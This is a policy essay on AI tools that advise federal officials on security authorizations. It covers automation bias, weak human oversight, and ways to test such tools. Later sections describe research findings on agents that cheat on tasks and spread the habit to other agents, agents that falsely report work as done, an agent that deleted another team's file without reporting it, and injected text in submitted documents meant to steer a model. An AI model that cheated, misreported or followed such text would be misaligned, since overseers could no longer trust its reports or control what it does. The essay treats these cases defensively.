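One minute is enough to read a score and a summary but not to open the evidence. In the second row, the official can examine the escalated systems properly but will never see a false clearance, because the tool doesn't escalate those. The random sample in the third row offers some protection. If three of the 285 other systems are false clearances, a random 15 will include at least one of them about 15 percent of the time. If the errors persist and the official draws a new sample each week, the chance of having looked at one rises to about 80 percent after ten weeks, though the official still has to recognize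 the error.

Legally, the official makes the decision in all three rows, because NIST holds the person who signs responsible for understanding and accepting the risk. In practice, the tool makes the decision if the official would have signed even when its recommendation was wrong.

### "Untenable" at the Agriculture Department

At a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, rejected the usual advice to keep a human in the loop when agencies use AI. "I think that's untenable in our industry or in government," he said, because cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to do it. Rojas wants the tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

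Rojas was talking about AI agents in general, not about signing authorizations, and his conference remark isn't department policy. He also said that agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has analyzed its networks, isolated the exposed parts and built "a really good risk management framework". An authorizing official is supposed to make sure those conditions are met, so if agencies also took people out of authorization, nobody would be checking whether it was safe to take them out elsewhere.

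Officials from other agencies were more cautious. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favored keeping humans in the loop, and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult is still responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models that its staff can trust, and monitors them continuously. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers how they should and shouldn't use AI. Phogat's point about responsibility and Rojas's point about time can both be right, because an agency can easily keep a person responsible without giving that person time to check anything.

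### What the experiments measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence that should make a person doubt it. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. An official makes an error of commission by signing a recommendation to continue even though the attached scan shows that the website's isolated environment has stopped working. An error of omission happens when the environment fails but the official doesn't check it because the tool raised no alert.

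Psychologists first studied these errors in aviation and other work where people monitor machines. Experts made them as well as novices, and training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described one reason as an irony of automation. Organizations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask those same people to catch the machine's mistakes. A 2016 review found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Officials may therefore find a reliable tool's rare mistakes harder to catch.

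People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting advice they should have taken. Military history has examples of both. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, in units used to relying on its automated settings. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

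*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a similar task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They answered, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, so some of the switching was sensible, and these figures measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often its advice led them to a wrong answer.

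In 2025, Kahn and colleagues looked at errors more directly, giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These seem to be percentages of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. In a separate analysis of wrong advice alone, the estimated rates were about twice as high, at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

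The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. I doubt this is strong evidence of aversion, because the figure probably includes many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, would give about 524 trials, close to the paper's count of 516.

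The cadets switched more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain this difference, but the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct during practice compared with 52 percent for the public.

Practicing professionals can do much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. A tool that an agency buys should be wrong less than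 30 percent of the time, so the overall damage would be smaller in practice. The drop on each wrong suggestion is still worrying, because officials would also come to trust an authorization tool before its first serious mistake.

Doctors also sometimes fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

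Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. The professionals were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

### When a person adds something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 on average and by 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options. In over 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input,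 as an authorizing official would.

The average does not show a difference that matters more for authorization. One study in the analysis used the same design for three tasks, including these two.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were good at the task improved on the AI's results, while people who were bad at it overruled the AI when they should not have. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across all the experiments. Combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI did better. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

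An official who second-guesses the tool's reading of 400 account records is therefore likely to make the result worse, but may improve the recommendation by knowing that the paper process ends next month. This supports having people weigh the mission trade-offs while software does the counting. However, only three of the experiments had divided a task in advance between the person and the AI, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rule out zero.

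None of these studies tested an authorizing official.

| Evidence | Who took part | What resembles an authorization | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | General public | A security decision with advice | Ten seconds at most, and one correct answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | Future Army officers | People in training for responsibility | The same |
| The mammogram experiment | Radiologists | An expert reads evidence after the tool has earned trust | No mission to weigh against the risk |
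| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human resources and banking staff | A professional accepts or refuses a case | The cases are people, not computer systems |

The lending decisions are closest in form to an authorization, because a bank, like an agency, accepts some risk to get something it wants. An authorizing official has advantages that the participants lacked, including staff, more time for an important case and the power to order a test. But the official's evidence is much harder to check than a picture of an aircraft, and people defer more when checking is harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) label this kind of research as evidence transferred from other fields, and the label is right here too. The experiments give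 an agency good reason to test its own reviewers, but they can't be used to predict how many errors those reviewers will miss.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that a rule requiring human review can do harm even when everyone follows it. Green examined 41 policy documents, mostly laws and bills. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that a person have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining the word.

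The argument has two steps. First, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and don't notice how the algorithm has changed their thinking. Second, the policies make it acceptable to use algorithms that nobody would trust to decide alone. Having a human reviewer reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the leaders who bought the tool.

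Green's best example is a Wisconsin case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court let judges consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so its accuracy still needed to be checked even though a judge reviewed it. Green would apply the same reasoning to any tool that needs frequent overrides, and would either improve it or stop using it.

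Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit the justification for public review. Publishing the full justification for an authorization tool could help attackers, so an inspector general or another independent body might have to review part of it instead.

The argument only partly fits authorization. Green wrote mostly about judges, police officers and social workers, who have little say over the tools they use. An authorizing official is senior, often controls the system's budget, and was responsible for accepting its risk long before anyone proposed a tool, so blaming that person for a bad decision is less obviously unfair. But if a department's chief information officer buys one tool and tells thirty authorizing officials to use it, they are in much the same position as the judges,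 with little say over the tool.

### The reply that assessors already use checklists

Carroll responds to worries about automation bias by arguing that assessors already rely on checklists, and gives believable examples. Assessors routinely ask teams whose software runs in the cloud for documents about physical hardware, and some struggle with containers, which are basic to modern software.

This is a good answer to anyone who compares the tool with an ideal reviewer. An agency should compare the tool with the reviewers it actually has, and a tool could easily do better than a tired assessor filling out a form.

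However, the reply weakens the case for human review, because assessors who don't understand the system are badly placed to notice when the tool is wrong about it. They would resemble the people judging hotel reviews, whose involvement lowered accuracy. Carroll's plan to retrain compliance staff as supervisors of AI assessments depends on the staff learning enough to resemble the people identifying birds instead.

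The tool's errors may also be more alike than those of human assessors. Suppose 300 systems have one serious weakness each. Human assessors miss 20 percent of the weaknesses, leaving 60 of many kinds. The tool misses 10 percent, but all 30 are of the same kind because it has one blind spot. The tool leaves half as many weaknesses, but an attacker who discovers the blind spot can use one method on all 30 systems. The checklist reply would justify replacing a poor process with a better one, but not giving up the independent tests that might find such a blind spot.

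### Blame and cover

Officials' incentives already contribute to delay, and they would also affect how officials use recommendations. An official who fears blame only for a breach can safely put off acting on a recommendation to continue. Ignoring a recommended restriction is risky, because investigators would find the warning in the file after a breach. Such an official will tend to reject good advice to continue and accept bad advice to restrict.

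Similarly, Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which has raised detention rates. The studies don't establish that fear of blame is the cause, but judges face much the same imbalance as the authorizing official, because the public hears about released defendants who commit crimes but seldom about detained defendants who could safely have been released.

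An official under pressure to move fast has an incentive to sign a favorable recommendation. The 2026 defense law requires officials to justify delays in writing, and the recommendation gives them a convenient reason not to delay. Signing takes a second, and if a breach follows, the official can say that an approved tool rated the risk acceptable.

These two habits damage accountability in different ways. The fearful official remains clearly responsible, but only for breaches, so nobody answers to applicants who lose a service. The hurried official spreads responsibility until it is hard to tell who holds it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its human operators. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

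An agency could make such evasion harder by recording who chose the tool, who set its threshold and who decided how many systems each official would cover. Those people should be accountable for a faulty tool or an impossible workload, and the official for missing problems that a careful person could have found in the time available.

### Remedies

The official could read a page of facts about the system and write down a provisional decision before opening the recommendation. According to Green, experiments show that this can improve decisions made with an algorithm. But in the aircraft experiments, everyone answered before seeing any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer. Writing down a decision first also takes time, so an official might do it only for escalated systems and a random sample of the others. An auditor could then use these records to see how often the recommendation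 changed the official's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

Showing the official the strongest reason against a recommendation might work better than explaining why it is right, because a counterargument gives the official something to check. Most tools provide explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that these made no significant difference to results, and Green cites studies in which they increased trust in wrong advice. For the benefits website, the counterargument could be that the backup policy is the only evidence that restoration works, and that nobody has recorded a drill. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, which supports showing counterarguments without testing the idea directly. A second model or a human assessor should write the objection, since the model that made the recommendation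 may fail to detect its own mistake.

**Inserting known bad cases.** If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, an official who examines 15 a week will meet a wrong one about every 13 weeks and may stop looking for them. Staff could plant one wrong recommendation a week, based on a mistake the tool has really made, such as listing a machine that doesn't exist. The evidence that this keeps people alert is indirect, mainly the finding that people check constantly accurate aids less. But planting errors is one of the best ways to measure how often an official catches them. An official who catches 40 of 50 planted errors in a year probably detects between about 67 and 89 percent of errors of that kind. The planted case should concern a fictional system, so that a careless signature can't authorize anything real.

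**Limiting caseload.** *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier findings on time pressure conflict and that its effect may depend on the task. The case for limiting each official's caseload therefore rests mostly on arithmetic. If each of 300 systems needs a twenty-minute review every two weeks, the work takes 50 hours a week, or five officials at ten hours each. An agency that can't spare five officials could review a shared platform once for all the systems on it, or review low-impact systems less often. It should do so openly instead of letting one person sign 150 reviews a week.

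**Requiring reasons for agreement as well as override.** In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff who override a screening algorithm must justify it in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Rules like this discourage careless overrides, but they also make agreeing easier than overriding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Requiring a reason for agreement too would remove the imbalance, though officials may paste the same sentence into every form or have a language model write it. A better rule might require officials to name one piece of evidence they opened and say what it showed.

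Training also belongs on the list, but the older research suggests it is unlikely to be enough, and the effects of training and ability can't be separated in the West Point results.

### What an override rate can't show

An official's override rate is easy to misread, though agencies will want to track it because they can collect it easily. In each of these invented cases, an official receives 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20, a rate of 2 percent.

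| Official and tool | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Good ones overridden | Wrong ones signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful official, good tool | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive official, poor tool | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |
| Suspicious official, excellent tool | 2 | 1 | 19 | 1 |

The 2 percent override rate alone doesn't show whether officials trust the tool for good reason, as a vendor could claim, or sign anything, as a critic could claim. Srivastava and Sah separate the chance that a tool fails from the chance that someone acts on the failure, and an override rate mixes the two. An agency needs to know the share of wrong recommendations that the official signed, which is zero in the first row and 98 percent in the second.

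Setting a minimum override rate would make matters worse. Under some European and British guidance, regulators may treat a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An official under pressure to disagree could reject a few sound recommendations each month just to look independent.

Override rates are more informative when an agency separates them by direction. An official who often overrides "continue" and never overrides "restrict" may be protecting their career, or may have a tool that is too lenient. To find out which, the agency can have a second reviewer decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the signature. If the reviewer rechecked 100 of the 980 signed recommendations in the table's second row, about ten would turn out to be wrong.

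## What evidence should an agency demand before relying on such a tool?

A second reviewer can count the wrong recommendations an official signed only if there is a way to tell which were wrong. When researchers test software that reads mammograms, a biopsy can often show whether the software was right. An agency has no such check on whether it was right to let a benefits website run last year, so any accuracy figure from a vendor depends on what the vendor counted as a correct recommendation.

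### The missing answer key

High agreement with past authorization decisions could simply mean that a tool has automated the agency's old habits. Each past authorization has a package and a decision, and a vendor can train a model to predict the decision from the package. But officials favor different controls, and applicants look for lenient officials, as Carroll reports. Two nearly identical systems may therefore have received opposite decisions, and the model would treat both as correct. If tidy packages were approved more easily, the model will learn to favor tidiness. An official may also have authorized a system for a reason outside the package, such as a paper process that was about to end.

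Breaches are too rare and too random to be a good test of the tool, although they look more objective. Suppose an agency has 200 systems, 10 of which carry an unacceptable risk. Each of those 10 has a 5 percent chance of a detected breach in a year, and each of the other 190 has a 0.2 percent chance. The agency would detect an average of 0.88 breaches a year, 0.5 from the first group and 0.38 from the second. It would detect none in about two years out of five. When it did detect one, there would be a 43 percent chance that the official had been right to accept that system's risk.

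Many intrusions go unnoticed, especially on poorly monitored systems, so a model trained on detected breaches could learn to associate poor monitoring with safety. Nobody knows, either, whether the systems that officials kept offline would have been harmed.

An agency has to produce its own evidence. It can replay past cases, convene experts, deliberately introduce faults and run the tool in the background.

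### Replaying past cases

In a replay, staff give the tool the evidence as it stood on the day of an old decision, then compare its recommendation with what people learned afterward. The best cases are those where later events showed which decision was right. Suppose a penetration test in June found that anyone could read applicants' files because of faulty code in place since January. A recommendation in March to continue authorization without conditions was then a false clearance, even if the official agreed with it at the time.

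The tool must not be able to look up what happened next. An agent with access to the agency's network might find the June report or the official's March signature. NIST found a similar problem when it reviewed old evaluations of AI agents. The agents had solved tasks with information they wouldn't have had in the realistic setting, which NIST calls solution contamination. People checked each case of cheating that NIST reported, but its review tool may have missed others. An agency should run replays on an isolated copy of the records. It should also prefer cases that never became public, because a model's training data may include accounts of a famous breach.

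Replaying settled cases through the tool takes little work, and staff can repeat it in a day. It is a good way to identify a poor tool, but it provides much weaker grounds for approving one because the settled cases include only weaknesses that somebody eventually found.

### Blind expert panels

Several experts can read the same authorization package without seeing the tool's recommendation or the official's decision. Each should write down a verdict before the group discusses the case, because these first verdicts show how much competent people disagree. If three experts split on a case, a tool whose recommendation matches the minority verdict is not clearly wrong, though perhaps it should have abstained.

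The panel should answer factual questions separately from questions about how much risk is acceptable. Its members may agree that the isolated environment stops nine out of ten malicious uploads but disagree about whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The agency should therefore give them the official's written risk limit and ask whether the remaining risk exceeds it.

Panels are expensive. If three experts each spend two hours on each of 200 packages, the work takes 1,200 hours, more than half of one person's working year. The experts also see only what is in the package, so they will miss a server that nobody put in the inventory, just as the tool will. But they can grade the officials' past decisions on the same cases, which gives the agency the measure of its present process that it needs to judge whether the tool would be an improvement.

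### Deliberately inserted faults

Staff can create test cases with known answers by introducing faults themselves. On a copy of the benefits website filled with invented applicants, they might switch off the isolated environment, reopen a former employee's account or stop five servers from reporting. They might also replace the record of a backup drill with a policy that merely requires one. In each case the tool should escalate or abstain. The agency also needs to test the tool on unbroken copies, because a tool that escalated everything would catch every fault.

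The same approach can expose an agent that cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into coding and computer-terminal tasks so that software can identify cheating automatically. The usual methods rely on human inspectors or AI judges, and both can be unreliable. An agency could leave an old test report containing a distinctive number where the agent will find it. If that number turns up in the new assessment, the agent copied the result instead of running the test.

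Inserting faults gives clearer results than any other test here, but it only covers faults that somebody thought of. The people who choose the faults should therefore be independent of the people who built the tool, and the vendor shouldn't see the list. These tests are separate from the planted recommendations used to check whether an official is paying attention.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the tool makes recommendations about live systems, and staff record them without showing them to the official. The agency learns what laboratory tests can't show, such as whether the data feeds keep working over a weekend, how many alarms the tool raises in a week and how often it abstains. Staff should seal each recommendation before the official decides, so that nobody can alter it afterward.

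The records can easily make the tool look more accurate than it is. If the tool clears a change and the official approves it, the log shows agreement, although both may be wrong, so someone has to investigate a random sample of those agreements. The human reviewer also has to be tested separately, because shadow mode doesn't show how officials will behave once they can see the tool's advice.

### A tool that is right 90 percent of the time

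Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 are unacceptable, and a tool judges both kinds correctly 90 percent of the time.

| | Tool escalates | Tool clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable changes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 45 of the 50 bad changes. It also raises 95 needless escalations, so only about 32 percent of its 140 escalations are warranted.

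Overall accuracy is misleading because a program that cleared everything would be right 95 percent of the time. If a needless escalation counts as one unit of harm and a false clearance as 99, the tool's 95 needless escalations and 5 false clearances total 590 units (95 + 5 × 99). Clearing everything would total 4,950 units, and sending everything to an official who never errs would total 950. On those assumptions the tool is well worth having, even though two-thirds of its alarms are false.

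The share of real alarms depends heavily on how common bad changes are. The next table keeps the same tool and varies only that.

| Unacceptable changes in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Needless escalations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

An agency should ask how often the tool misses bad changes and how often it flags good ones, then apply those two error rates to its own mix of cases. A vendor that tests its product on equal numbers of good and bad changes can truthfully report that 90 percent of the alarms were real. At an agency where 1 percent of changes are bad, 11 out of 12 alarms from the same product would be false. The agency should also ask for both error rates behind results such as the Army's 89 percent for AI Flow and 87 percent for Panoptic Junction.

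Misses are harder to find than false alarms because they are scattered among the 860 changes that the tool cleared. A reviewer who examined 100 of those changes at random would have a 54 percent chance of seeing none of the five misses. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to examine about 390.

### How many clean tests are enough

A vendor may report that its tool caught all 60 serious faults in a test. A tool that misses 5 percent of such faults would still catch all 60 about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95 to the 60th power), assuming the faults are independent. The result therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

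In general, the highest miss rate p that remains plausible after n clean tests satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is close to 3 divided by n.

| Serious faults tested, none missed | Miss rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agency that wants to show a miss rate below 1 percent needs about 300 tests with no misses. If the tool misses one fault, the agency needs 473 tests in total to support the same claim. The agency should set the number of tests in advance, because a tester who keeps adding faults until the results look good could pass a tool that misses too many.

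The faults must also be independent. Suppose staff create 300 faults by writing ten versions of each of 30 kinds, and the tool either catches every version of a kind or misses them all. The test then has only 30 independent results, so even if the tool catches every fault, a miss rate of almost 10 percent remains plausible. Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to fail in clusters, so the number of different kinds of fault matters more than the total number of faults.

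Waiting for enough real unacceptable changes to test the tool would take too long. If 50 of every 1,000 changes are unacceptable, an agency would have to review 6,000 changes to find 300 unacceptable ones, and many of those would not be serious. Deliberately inserting faults can provide enough test cases, and running the tool in shadow mode shows whether those faults resemble real ones.

### Rules that apply to the tool itself

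A tool that collects scans, holds credentials and stores findings is an information system, so it needs its own authorization to operate. The official who signs that authorization shouldn't rely on the tool's assessment of itself. If the vendor runs the model in a commercial cloud, the agency must also accept the risk of sending its findings there.

The White House's AI policy for agencies, memorandum M-25-21, requires them to accept the risk of certain AI uses in writing, and states that this does not replace the authorization of the system (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). An agency may therefore need separate signatures for running the tool and for using its advice.

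The memorandum covers machine learning and generative AI, but not systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It therefore covers a language model that judges the recovery plan, but not the nightly check for unused accounts or a decision tree that staff wrote by hand. If a tool combines AI with such rules, the requirements apply only to its AI functions.

Most of the obligations concern "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on privacy, access to critical government services, critical infrastructure, and information the government has marked as sensitive or classified. Vought's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact includes deciding who may receive federal benefits and controlling the security of government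 facilities, but not authorizing an information system.

The general definition could still cover the tool. Taking the benefits website offline would cut people off from a critical service, and wrongly leaving it online could expose their income records. An agency might argue that the tool only informs the official's decision. Vought allows for that argument, since AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result, but human oversight does not by itself exempt a tool. If an official signs 285 recommendations without reading them, the tool's output is the principal basis for those decisions in any ordinary sense. Vought's account of how AI can cause harm also includes an application that "silently declines to take an action", as a tool does when it fails to escalate.

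An agency should treat the tool as high-impact wherever it advises on systems that handle benefits, sensitive personal data or safety. It could reasonably decide otherwise for a web page of cafeteria menus.

Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real-world outcomes. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can send it cases and observe the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment, have someone uninvolved in development review it, monitor the tool, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Affected people should be able to appeal where appropriate. That requirement doesn't suit this use well, because an applicant who can't reach a suspended website has less need for a review of the tool's reasoning than for another way to apply.

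Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, but must report the waiver to OMB and normally publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. A trial in shadow mode should easily qualify for this exemption, and officials don't base any decisions on its output anyway.

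### Where the rules stop

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. These systems include classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or military command, and other policies govern the AI in them. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact practices. A tool that runs on an ordinary network but advises on a national security system may not be a component of that system, so the agency's lawyers would have to decide which policy applies. A defense agency could adopt the memorandum's tests voluntarily, since the reasons for them are at least as strong where a failure could kill people.

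Detailed security controls for AI are still unfinished. NIST is developing overlays for AI, a project it announced in August 2025. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls made by tailoring a baseline to a particular use. The five planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

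In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of its control overlay for predictive AI, the kind that computes a score from data. No other overlay has progressed further. In October, the agency renamed the project after an executive order required departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists the concept paper and the outline, but no initial public draft.

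A model that scores risk could fall under the predictive overlay, while one that reads policies or attacks a test copy of a system would fall under one of the other overlays. An agency buying such a tool in late 2026 must tailor the existing controls itself and record its choices so that it can compare them with the overlays later.

### A central store of weaknesses

The tool needs data on which accounts are open, which servers have stopped reporting and which flaws the official has agreed to tolerate for six months. An intruder who copied this data for 200 systems could use it to plan an attack on each, and one who could change it might do more damage by making a compromised server look healthy.

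Carroll's warning about collecting vulnerability data across the government applies on a smaller scale inside one agency. The agency can store different programs' data separately, give the tool read-only access that expires quickly, and delete raw scans once staff no longer need them as evidence. Vought advises agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training commercial products on federal data without permission. The agency should refuse this tool's vendor that permission, because a model trained on the agency's weaknesses might reveal them to another customer.

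The tool's impact rating should reflect all the findings it holds, taken together. Findings about a hundred low-impact systems may deserve stronger protection than any one of those systems, especially if they show how the systems connect. Before the agency loads live data, an independent team should try to read one program's findings through another program's account.

### Evidence written by the party being judged

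The team that wants the benefits website authorized also writes its security plan. Human assessors know this and discount what they read. A model might not, and the team can learn which wording gets a favorable recommendation. Even without lying, people will use certain phrases if plans that contain them pass more often, and after a year they will be writing their plans to suit the tool.

A test with paired documents can measure how much the tool's recommendations depend on writing quality rather than facts. In one kind of pair, the facts are identical but one document is better written, and the recommendation should stay the same. In the other, the wording is nearly identical but a crucial fact differs, such as whether the last backup drill succeeded, and the recommendation should change.

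A document can also contain text meant to steer the model that reads it, and the person submitting the document may not know the text is there. On November 9, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defenses against them, with comments open until December 18. Until the guidance is final, an agency can limit the damage through the tool's design. The part of the tool that reads outside documents shouldn't be able to change thresholds, close findings or run commands. Where a machine can be checked directly, the result should count for more than the document, and a person should review any discrepancy between the two.

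### Errors that spread between agencies

Agencies that use the same tool share its blind spots, and agents that share records may also spread new faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task in a way that satisfies an automated check. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

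Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave little protection, since 34 percent of the agents that saw the rejected cheat still cheated. Agents also carried the habit over to new work. When given a different problem and an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

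These agents weren't assessing security controls, so the percentages won't apply here. But Carroll's proposed reciprocity agents would pass findings between agencies in much the same way, and a shared file of assessments would show each agent how others had obtained a pass. Agencies should share the original evidence and have each agent reach its own verdict before it receives the others' verdicts. Staff should also remove rejected work from the records that agents can read, but keep it where investigators can find it. If one agency discovers a false clearance, every other agency using the tool should learn of it quickly and rerun its own cases.

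### Model updates

Test results describe one version of a tool, so each update makes them less reliable. But a vendor that never updates the tool leaves it exposed to new attacks. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning of the logician Kurt Gödel, that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

Vought defines a "significant modification" as one that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. An agency has to test an update to know whether it meets that definition. It should therefore lock the tool's version in the contract, receive updates on a separate copy and rerun the inserted-fault tests there before switching. It should test changes to the model's instructions, the evidence feeds or the thresholds the same way.

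After an update, staff should look at every case whose verdict changed, not just compare totals. Two versions might each miss 3 faults out of 300 but have no miss in common, in which case the update has fixed three misses and introduced three others. The test set also becomes less useful over time, because a vendor that hears about each failure will fix those particular failures. Vought advises agencies to check that developers are not relying on the test data to train their systems. Keeping part of the set secret and replacing some of it every few months would make such training much harder.

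### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent told to restore the benefits website from its backups could spend an hour doing so, or it could skip the work and write that the restoration succeeded. The authorization package would contain the same sentence either way. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results for several models that Gray Swan's front page doesn't show.

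The right-hand column below shows how many false results an agency would receive from 300 control checks if the agent cheated on them at the same rate.

| Model | Runs with cheating | False results in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 56 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 153 |
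| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 188 |

The scenarios aren't control assessments, and cheating in them includes more than false reports. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so an agency should know which model a product uses and whether the vendor can swap it for a cheaper one.

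A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other ways. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of resistance to instructions hidden in outside material, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less. A tool that reads documents from the party it judges needs both a low cheating rate and resistance to hidden instructions.

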